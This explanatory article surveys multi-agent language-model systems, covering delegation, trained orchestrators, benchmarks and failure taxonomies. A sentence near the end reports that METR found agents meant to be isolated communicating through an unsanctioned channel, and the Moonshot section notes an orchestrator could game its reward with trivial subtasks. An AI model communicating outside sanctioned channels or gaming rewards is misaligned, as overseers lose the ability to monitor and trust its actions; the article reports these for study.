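$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s', o')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward collected on the way, $k$ the number of steps the option takes, $s'$ the state where it stops, and $\gamma$ a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, with no reward on the way. An option that takes two steps to a state worth 8 has a value of about 6.5, and one that takes five steps to a state worth 10 has a value of about 5.9, so the controller picks the shorter one. The calculation does not involve the individual steps.

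Sutton and colleagues also showed that a controller does at least as well if it checks the values at every step and interrupts an option once another choice has a higher value. Anthropic's 2025 lead agent could not interrupt its subagents in this way.

Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning, from 1993, has several levels of managers. In their maze, each manager is responsible for a square region and sends the manager below it to one part of that region. Two rules govern the hierarchy:

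- **Reward hiding.** A manager rewards a worker for carrying out its order, even if the order turns out to be useless.
- **Information hiding.** A worker receives its own order but not the goal behind it, and a manager receives only a coarse description of where things are.

If a manager sends a worker to the north-east quarter and the goal is somewhere else, the worker still gets its full reward for getting there. Otherwise, the manager's mistake would cause the worker to unlearn a skill it had performed correctly.

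Language-model subagents usually work under something close to information hiding, where the subagent sees little of the orchestrator's wider goal and the orchestrator sees little of how the subagent does its work. This does little harm in a maze, because "go to the north-east quarter" has only one meaning. Instructions in ordinary language are more ambiguous, and a subagent that doesn't know an instruction's purpose has less information to help interpret it.

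### One delegation, step by step

A typical delegation between language-model agents goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator plans how to split the task.
2. It writes an instruction for each piece.
3. It chooses the context, tools and model for each subagent.
4. The subagents run, often in parallel.
5. Each returns a summary, sometimes with files or references.
6. The orchestrator checks the summaries and may delegate again.
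7. It combines the results into an answer.

When planning, the orchestrator also decides how much effort a task needs, and models did this poorly at first. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers then added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

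For the second step, Anthropic recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. In the fourth step, its lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each subagent uses three or more tools at once. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. After the last step, a separate agent matches claims in the finished report to their sources.

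Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, condense the second and third steps into one formula. They describe any agent by four parts,

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $C$ the context, $T$ the set of tools and $M$ the underlying model. The first two determine what the agent works from, and the other two what it is able to do. Many earlier systems varied only some of these. Some gave each subagent a fresh context but the same abilities, and others offered a fixed list of roles that a developer had written in advance. AOrchestra fills in all four parts anew for each subtask, whereas a manager in Smith's contract net could only choose among processors that already existed.

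The orchestrator in this system has only two actions. *Delegate* creates a subagent from the four parts and returns the subagent's result, any relevant files or references, and error messages if the subagent failed. *Finish* ends the task with an answer. The orchestrator cannot search the web or run a command itself.

Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with other agent systems on general research questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. These are the average success rates at the first attempt:

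| Model | AOrchestra | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.4% | 45.1% |

The advantage depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a simpler system completed more of the software repairs, 84% compared with 76%. Some of the comparison systems may also have run under poor conditions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed only 25% of the repairs with Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, while a plain loop of reasoning and tool use completed 63% with the same model.

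Developers can also improve the orchestrator separately. Training it to imitate expert delegations raised its score on the research questions by 11.5 points. In another experiment, a second model repeatedly rewrote the orchestrator's prompt based on its results and costs. This raised the score by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

### A research question worked through

Here is an invented example. A user asks which of two towns, Alder or Birch, reduced road deaths by a larger percentage after lowering its speed limit. The orchestrator creates two subagents and runs them in parallel:

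| Part | Alder subagent | Birch subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find road deaths in Alder in the year before and the year after the change | Find the same figures for Birch |
| Context | The date of Alder's change | The date of Birch's change, and a note that its records are scanned |
| Tools | Web search | Web search and a program for reading scanned pages |
| Model | A small, cheap one | A larger one that reads images well |

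The Alder subagent opens a dozen pages and finds the town's annual report, which gives a fall in deaths from 20 to 14. According to a footnote, the second figure leaves out the motorway, where four of the earlier 20 deaths occurred. The subagent returns only the two totals and a link to the report. The Birch subagent returns 40 and 32.

The orchestrator calculates from these summaries that deaths fell by 30% in Alder and 20% in Birch, so it answers "Alder". But on a like-for-like basis, deaths in Alder fell from 16 to 14, or 12.5%, so the correct answer is Birch.

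The Alder subagent followed its instruction, but it did not know about the comparison with another town, so it had no reason to treat the footnote as important. The orchestrator could not notice the problem either, because the footnote never entered its context. Instructing the subagent to report what each figure includes, or telling it about the comparison, would probably have prevented the error. The orchestrator could still catch the error by following the link, but only if something prompts it to check.

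Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with real documents in *SPD-RAG*. They used 102 questions that each required information from several financial reports or academic papers, about 11 documents on average. A separate subagent searched each document, and a stronger model combined their findings. This system scored 58.1 out of 100. A single model with every document in its context scored 68.0, and an ordinary search system, which passes only the best-matching extracts to a model, scored 33.0.

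Dividing the work therefore lowered the score by about 10 points and cut the cost by 62%. Summaries can account for only part of the lost points, because the subagents also used a cheaper model and read extracts instead of full documents. The gap was larger on questions that depended on finding a single fact, where the full-context model scored 86.6 and all the search-based systems scored between 69 and 74.

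### The argument over shared context

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published accounts of multi-agent systems a day apart. They seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic reported that its system performed much better than a single agent but used a large number of tokens. In Cognition's *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that agents working in parallel make fragile products.

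In Yan's example, subagents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first misreads its instruction and produces a background that looks like Super Mario. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The final agent then has to combine these two faulty parts.

Copying the user's request to both subagents does not solve this, because the conversation may have covered many details over several turns. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of what each agent has done. But even with that record, two subagents running at the same time cannot see each other's current work. Every action involves unstated choices that can conflict, so the subagents may produce a bird and a background in different visual styles.

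He preferred a single agent that works through the task in order. When its history grows too long, another model compresses it into the main events and decisions. He admitted that this is hard to get right. Like a subagent's summary, the compressed history may omit a detail that turns out to matter later.

Yan supports the argument with examples and experience but no measurements. The best example comes from 2024 coding tools in which a large model described a change in words and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions, so developers mostly went back to having one model decide on the change and make it. The written instructions were enough to cause errors even though nothing ran in parallel.

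The two companies were also describing different work. Anthropic's subagents only read. If two of them run the same search, the system wastes tokens, but neither breaks the other's work. Subagents that write code have to agree on names, formats and style. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for its design, and Yan later wrote that both articles had pointed to read-only subagents as the first good use.

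Subagents that only read can still make conflicting choices. The Alder and Birch subagents changed nothing, but they used conflicting rules for which deaths to count, and neither stated its rule.

In Anthropic's analysis, token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in BrowseComp performance. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget, so a developer may get more for their money from a stronger model than from more agents.

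### What the companies have built since

Ten months later, Cognition was running multi-agent systems. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against having several agents write in parallel, but describes three arrangements that the company uses or has tested.

In the first, Devin writes code and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer worked best with none of the coding agent's context, which is the opposite of Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Yan's explanation is that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions can question them. The coding agent then uses its fuller context to decide which reported bugs to fix. Yan gives no false-alarm rate and no figures for a reviewer with shared context, so it is hard to tell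 how much withholding the context helps.

The second arrangement lets a cheap model consult an expensive one. It did not work well with SWE-1.5, Cognition's fast model, which was bad at detecting when it needed help and formulating questions. Copying its entire context to the stronger model worked better than letting it select what to send. Consultation between two strong models, Claude and GPT, brought gains on the hardest problems. With that pair, the choice of model depended more on which was better at a particular job, such as debugging or writing tests.

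The third is closest to Anthropic's design. A manager Devin splits a large task, starts child Devins, and coordinates them. At first the managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had hardly read, and wrote as if the children had the same context. The children did not pass on discoveries that affected the others' work. Yan reports that each problem took dedicated effort to fix. This arrangement is slightly at odds with his rule about parallel writing, since the children presumably write code too. It seems to depend on the manager dividing the task into pieces that overlap very little. He dismisses networks in which agents negotiate freely as mostly a distraction.

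According to Yan, Claude Code in June 2025 started subagents one at a time, usually only to answer questions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that users can now define their own subagents, and that Anthropic had sixteen copies of Claude build a C compiler in parallel. Yan points out that projects like the compiler have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Such a test is similar to the clicks in Simon's safe, which show when a dial is set correctly.

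### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

The systems described so far mostly rely on prompts to tell a general-purpose model how to delegate, but Moonshot AI trained its model to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a reinforcement-learning method that trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are earlier versions of the model whose weights stay frozen throughout. Moonshot starts with small subagents to save computation and switches to larger ones later.

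Freezing the subagents avoids the problem of working out which level caused a result. A final answer may be wrong because of a bad plan or one subagent's error, and it may be right even if some subagents did poorly. If both levels learned from the final result, training could penalise a subagent for the orchestrator's mistake. Dayan and Hinton avoided this by giving workers a separate reward. Moonshot's subagents do not learn, so they function as part of the orchestrator's environment.

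The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards starting subagents, because otherwise the orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself. Moonshot calls this serial collapse, and it resembles module collapse in a mixture of experts. But rewarding parallel work encourages the orchestrator to start many pointless subagents, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn both rewards by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the last term remains, which measures the quality of the final answer.

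Training also limits time, which Moonshot measures in critical steps. At each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own and then waits for its slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage takes 41 critical steps: one for the orchestrator and 40 for the longest subagent. Splitting the longest job into two of 22 steps raises the subagents' total from 62 to 66 steps but lowers the critical steps to 23. Adding ten more subagents with five steps each would cost money and save no time, but this measure would not penalise them because the count would stay at 23.

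The training tasks included broad searches, long documents and large batches of downloads, all difficult for one agent to finish within its limit. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel. During training, its accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose.

On broad searches, the trained system achieved an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task, and Zhang reports that its successor, K2.6, allows 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These are all the company's own figures.

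### E3-Orch

Critical steps measure time, but a swarm that finishes quickly can still be expensive. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) include cost in the reward and try to identify which of the orchestrator's decisions led to success. Their executors, the agents that do the subtasks, are also frozen.

The orchestrator works towards one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. For each milestone, it writes a plan listing the subtasks, the executor for each, and which subtasks depend on the output of others. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then reads the combined result and either sets the next milestone or gives its answer. In the Alder and Birch example, the first milestone could be finding out what each town counts as a road death, and the second could be collecting comparable figures.

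Liu and colleagues train the orchestrator by going back to one decision in a run, keeping everything before it, and letting the orchestrator choose again and continue from there. This makes the effect of a single decision easier to see than in ordinary training, which would compare complete runs that may differ in dozens of decisions. If three of four continuations succeed after one plan and only one of four after another, the plan is a likely reason for the difference. Repeating this at several points produces a tree of runs with shared beginnings.

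Some decisions end up with more continuations than others, so a plain success rate can mislead. If $k$ of $n$ continuations succeed, the performance reward is

$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed in all $n$ attempts, assuming that every rate was equally likely beforehand. It gives the following values:

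| Continuations | Successes | Success rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.996 |

A decision that worked on its only attempt gets a smaller reward than one that worked in two of four attempts. The reward rises quickly after the first few successes, so it measures confidence that a decision can work at all more than how reliably it works.

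A second reward compares a decision's later costs with those of its alternatives at the same point in the tree. A third reward goes to plans that are valid and run without failing.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator and tested it on mathematics, simulated household tasks, online shopping and research questions. It scored highest on all seven benchmarks, beating the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA, a set of research questions, it scored 45.7% with GPT-5-mini as the executor, compared with 29.1% for GPT-5-mini as a single agent in a plain tool-using loop. Three other trained orchestrators scored between 40% and 43%, so they achieved most of the same improvement over a single agent.

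The result is encouraging for Cognition's second arrangement because a small model learned to use a stronger one well. Yan had suspected that his failure with SWE-1.5 was a training problem.

Replacing the tree with independent runs lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points. Removing the cost reward lowered them by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, but raised token costs by 24% to 82%. During training, the orchestrator learned to send more of the mathematics and research calls to the cheaper of two executors, and more of the household tasks to the stronger one.

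Neither Moonshot nor Liu and colleagues reward the orchestrator separately for stopping at the right time. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, found no method that explicitly trains this decision, although a stopping rule is one of the three parts of an option. In E3-Orch, the orchestrator learns when to stop only indirectly, through training on milestones and plans.

### How well current models orchestrate

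In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types. To keep the orchestrator from relying on its own knowledge, they barred it from using tools or answering alone, and hid part of the task from it. All the orchestrators chose their subagents from the same pool of mostly small models.

The table gives averages for the three groups of tasks, which are divided by the main skill they require. Scoring differs between tasks, so the columns are not comparable.

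| System | Splitting the task | Delegating | Combining results | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 32.5 | 43.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.7 | 31.2 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | 29.3 | 23.0 | 16.6 | 23.8 |

Even GPT-5.4 did badly on some tasks, scoring 10% at finding the causes of software failures from logs and other records, and about the same in a treasure hunt that required two kinds of subagent. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

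Haiku 4.5 is the only model in the study that both orchestrated and worked alone. As an orchestrator, it did better than it did alone on six of the eight task types, but worse on batch downloads and failure analysis. The comparison is uneven because the orchestrator could also use other models from the pool. Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so how much it gained from subagents is unknown.

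Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten models, despite Moonshot's training. It was second only to GPT-5.4 on the delegation tasks, but scored 12 on broad web search. The low score may come partly from the unfamiliar setup and the weaker subagents. Kimi K2.5 also kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute Gemini's savings to less waiting and less repeated work.

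They also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated it and combined the results. Combining the results received the lowest grades overall, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. The test's rules may contribute to this, since an orchestrator that cannot use tools cannot directly check a doubtful summary. In the road-deaths example, it would have to send another subagent back to Alder's report.

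## When dividing work among agents helps and when it hurts

Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which builds on the one before, and an agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each step. The chance that it gets all ten right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Now add a second agent that checks every step before the next one starts, and that finds and repairs 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls to 1%, and the chance of ten correct steps rises to $0.99^{10}$, about 90%. For $n$ steps, an error rate $e$ and a check that repairs a fraction $c$ of the errors, the chance of success is

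$$\big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n.$$

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the checker is equally likely to catch any of them. These assumptions are doubtful when both agents run the same model, because the agents probably miss the same errors. The checker can also introduce errors by changing steps that were right.

| Assumption about the check | Errors left per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
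|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | 60% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 1% | 90% |
| Repairs 80%, but also spoils 1% of correct steps | about 2% | 82% |
| Misses half of all errors because of shared blind spots, and repairs 80% of the rest | 3% | 74% |

Errors that cluster by task have the opposite effect. If one task in twenty goes wrong at every step and the others have no errors, the error rate per step is still 5%, but 95% of tasks succeed without any check.

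Talking to each other can also make agents' errors more alike. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities for forecasting questions. In one case, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because no later agent checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

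### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- **Independent.** Three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and reads what they produce.
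- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also send each other some messages.

A configuration is one model running one structure on one benchmark. Earlier versions of the study had 180 configurations, from nine models, five structures and four benchmarks. The current version has 260 because it adds two benchmarks, each tested with eight models. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest in the main set include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

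All the structures had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also tried to match computation by giving each member of a group fewer iterations than the single agent, and they report an equal reasoning budget averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The match looks incomplete, because the single agent could take at most ten iterations, whereas three subagents with three iterations in each of five rounds could take 45 between them. The centralised groups also had almost the same success rate as the single agents but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. Some of the groups' gains may therefore come from extra computation. A shortage of total computation can't explain their losses, though each agent may still have had too little.

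The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
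| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all benchmarks and group structures, the average change was −0.3%, which hides everything of interest.

In the logs from one of the two extreme cases, a single agent answering a question about a merger searched the news, then the company's filings, then other sources one after another, but didn't cover enough of them. In a centralised group, one subagent read news and regulatory material, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each could do its part without the others' results.

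To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place, and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second, and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting was worth delegating, because looking up the recipe takes an agent no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

### What coordination costs

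Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the way groups divide a fixed budget. Three agents that share one agent's tokens each have less to reason with, and they spend some of it on messages. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, independent groups 11.4, decentralised groups 26.1, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. (These averages probably come from the 180 older configurations. The success rate given with them for single agents, 46.6%, matches the four original benchmarks, while the average over all six is 45.5%.)

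They also fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ for a group of $n$ agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. Their own experiment with up to nine agents on two models is less clear-cut, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

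Dividing work can also hurt when no agent checks the others' work. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' work can notice when one of them has overlooked something. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents failed to use information they had already established, compared with 24% for independent groups and 8% for centralised groups. Groups with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent groups made 4.6% more. Misread messages and tasks claimed by two agents caused errors in 12.4% of cases in hybrid groups, which use both kinds of communication, and in 1.8% of cases in centralised groups.

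The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 7.8-fold for decentralised groups, 5.1-fold for hybrid groups and 4.4-fold for centralised groups. The 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that results from coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. It cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because single agents already failed at more than half. Groups failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

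This estimate is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in independent groups, whose agents have nothing to coordinate. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once their analysis controlled for the other measurements. The figures for factual errors seem a better guide to what checking achieves, but they come from an unusually weak kind of independent group, one that took no majority vote. A vote could have removed some of the errors that the agents did not share.

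### A formula for choosing a structure

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to all 260 configurations. It predicts a success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents $n$, the single agent's score $P$, and measurements of coordination such as the number of messages. These are the terms that bear most on whether to add agents:

$$\text{success} = \dots + 0.250\,P + 0.040\,\log(1+n) - 0.236\,P\log(1+n) + \dots$$

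The formula rescales each quantity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding agents helps when $0.040 - 0.236P$ is above zero, or when $P$ is below about 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45% before rescaling. When one agent already does well, a group has less to add but takes just as much work to coordinate.

Results for individual models on SWE-bench Verified fit this idea. GPT-5-nano repaired 5% of the bugs alone and 35% in a centralised group. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 70% alone and between 45% and 60% in groups. Each configuration had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is typically 20 percentage points either way.

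The 45% boundary is much less certain than the formula makes it look. The 0.040 in the calculation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Configurations on the same benchmark also resemble each other, so 260 of them provide less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that combines $P$ with the number of agents was no longer significant ($p = 0.105$). The $0.250P$ term remained significant, and they take this to confirm that groups stop helping when single agents do well. But that term only shows that results tend to be better overall on tasks where one agent does well.

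The 45% boundary also has exceptions among the six benchmarks. Single agents scored 62.9% on Workbench, but decentralised groups still did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below 45%, but groups did almost no better.

Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents do worse on tasks with many tools, but the evidence for this has similar problems. The effect was not significant in the stricter analysis. Groups did fairly well on Workbench, which has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark in the study, while centralised groups did badly on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

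The full formula explained 37% of the variance in configurations held back from the fitting. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full formula correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of held-out cases, but these came from benchmarks already used to fit it. Kim and colleagues also tested it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It ranked the hybrid structure first for all three, but a centralised or decentralised group did better each time.

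### More agents or more computation

Groups of agents usually use more tokens than single agents, so a fair test has to give both the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared them with equal budgets for thinking, using three families of models and questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat the groups.

The explanation it offers comes from information theory. Let $X$ be the documents that a subagent reads, $Y$ the summary it writes, and $Z$ an answer that the orchestrator bases only on the summary. The data processing inequality then says that

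$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The answer cannot contain more information about the documents than the summary does. In the road-deaths example, the footnote about the motorway was in $X$ but not in $Y$.

The inequality only limits what a group can know. A single agent with everything in its context may overlook the footnote, particularly if the context is long, and a good summary could draw attention to it. The inequality explains why dividing work can lose information, but it does not show that one agent will use its information better.

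Whether multi-agent systems appear to help depends heavily on what they are compared with. A single model can use extra computation without any coordination by answering the same question several times and returning the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *PACE* (2026) reanalyses results from Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which multi-agent systems beat a single attempt by one model in 42% of comparisons but beat self-consistency in only 25%. The second figure is somewhat biased against multi-agent systems because it uses the best baseline score from several runs. In one comparison at similar levels of computation, however, debate between agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points, and a method that combines several models' answers beat it by 2.7.

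### How groups fail

Success rates do not show what went wrong in a run, so Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces, the full logs of what agents wrote and did. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three of the experts labelled some traces separately and agreed closely. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

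| Group of failures | Share of all failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

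"Misalignment" here means only that agents fail to work together. Each group's share is the sum of the shares for the types in it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives group shares of 42%, 37% and 21%, which come from an earlier version of MAST based on about 200 traces.

In one of the traces, an agent that operated a phone service did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of the failures. Many of the more common types, such as repeating steps, can also happen to an agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues did not label single-agent runs for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how many failures came from dividing the work.

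The share of each failure type also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST have a common orchestrator and workspace. Repeating steps, losing the conversation's history and restarting it do not arise when each agent has a private context. These three types account for about a fifth of the failures in MAST. Teams with private contexts have other problems instead, such as an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs.

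A frequent failure may be minor. For example, an agent that repeats a search may waste tokens but still get the right answer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Wrong verification was the failure that best distinguished the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% and 50%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because approving a wrong answer counts as both a wrong verification and a failed run.

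Cemri and colleagues have more direct evidence that better checks help. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive. Its reviewers often checked little more than whether the code compiled, so they approved a chess program that did not enforce the game's rules. Two changes each raised ChatDev's success rate with the same underlying model. Adding a check against the overall purpose of the task raised it by 15.6%, and giving the chief executive the final word, so that other agents could not end a discussion early, raised it by 9.4%.

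### Between central and decentralised control

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied the balance between central and decentralised control, which most comparisons treat as separate designs. It used two existing systems with the same five agents and the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In MetaAgent, a controller plans the work, assigns it and reviews the results. In AgentNet, the agent that holds a piece of work decides whether to do it, split it or forward it to another agent.

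A setting $d$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, MetaAgent receives the whole question, and at 1, AgentNet does. At any setting in between, a coordinator splits the question into pieces, sends each one to AgentNet with probability $q$ and otherwise to MetaAgent, and combines the results. The setting determines both $q$ and the size of the pieces:

$$q(d) = \begin{cases} 2d & \text{for } 0 < d \le 0.5 \text{ (small pieces)} \\ 2d - 1 & \text{for } 0.5 < d < 1 \text{ (larger pieces)} \end{cases}$$

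Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings on five sets of reasoning questions. They ran MMLU-Pro twice, because the agents keep experience from earlier questions and this experience could come from a different test or from MMLU-Pro itself. The table shows average accuracy:

| Questions | MetaAgent only ($d=0$) | Best setting in between | $q$ at that setting | AgentNet only ($d=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
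| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% | almost 1 | 95.3% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 66.7% | 0.2 | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 85.6% | 1 | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% | 0.5 and almost 0 (tied) | 64.3% |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 73.0% | almost 0 | 55.4% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | almost 0 | 4.2% |

In five of the six cases, a setting in between did better than either end. But most of the winning settings hardly mix central and decentralised control, so these results don't show that a mixture works best. With $q$ at 1 or almost 0, practically every piece goes to the same system. Only AIME has a clear winner that uses both, and there the setting with $q$ almost 0 scored less than one point lower.

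Splitting the question seems to matter more. MetaAgent does nearly all the work at both $d = 0$ and $d = 0.0001$, but the coordinator splits the question and combines the answers only at 0.0001. Accuracy was higher at that setting on BBH (75.0%, up from 21.7%), the first version of MMLU-Pro (82.4%, up from 66.2%) and SMFR (41.1%, up from 24.3%), but slightly lower on AIME. Peng and colleagues do not claim that mixing causes the gains, and they note that they cannot separate the effect of splitting the question from that of combining the answers.

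Dividing work into small pieces gave more consistent results than dividing it into large ones. The variance between repeated runs was 1.1 to 4 times as high with larger pieces, perhaps because each one leaves the receiving system more choices. The study did not test an agent working alone, so it helps with choosing between kinds of group but not with deciding whether to use a group at all.

All these comparisons also assume that agents communicate only through the channels their designers gave them. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, so a system's actual structure can differ from its design.

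### Matching the structure to the task

A single agent is usually the better choice when each step depends on the exact result of the previous one, as in PlanCraft, or when several agents would have to make compatible changes to the same thing, which was Yan's objection to parallel coding. It is also the sensible default when the model already does the task well. The exact threshold of 45% is doubtful, but trying a single agent first takes little effort and shows how much room there is for improvement. As models get better, more tasks will probably suit a single agent.

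**A central orchestrator** suits work that splits into pieces agents can finish separately, but whose results must be combined into one answer. Finance Agent is the best example. The orchestrator should also be able to check the agents' results, because much of its advantage over independent agents seems to come from catching omissions.

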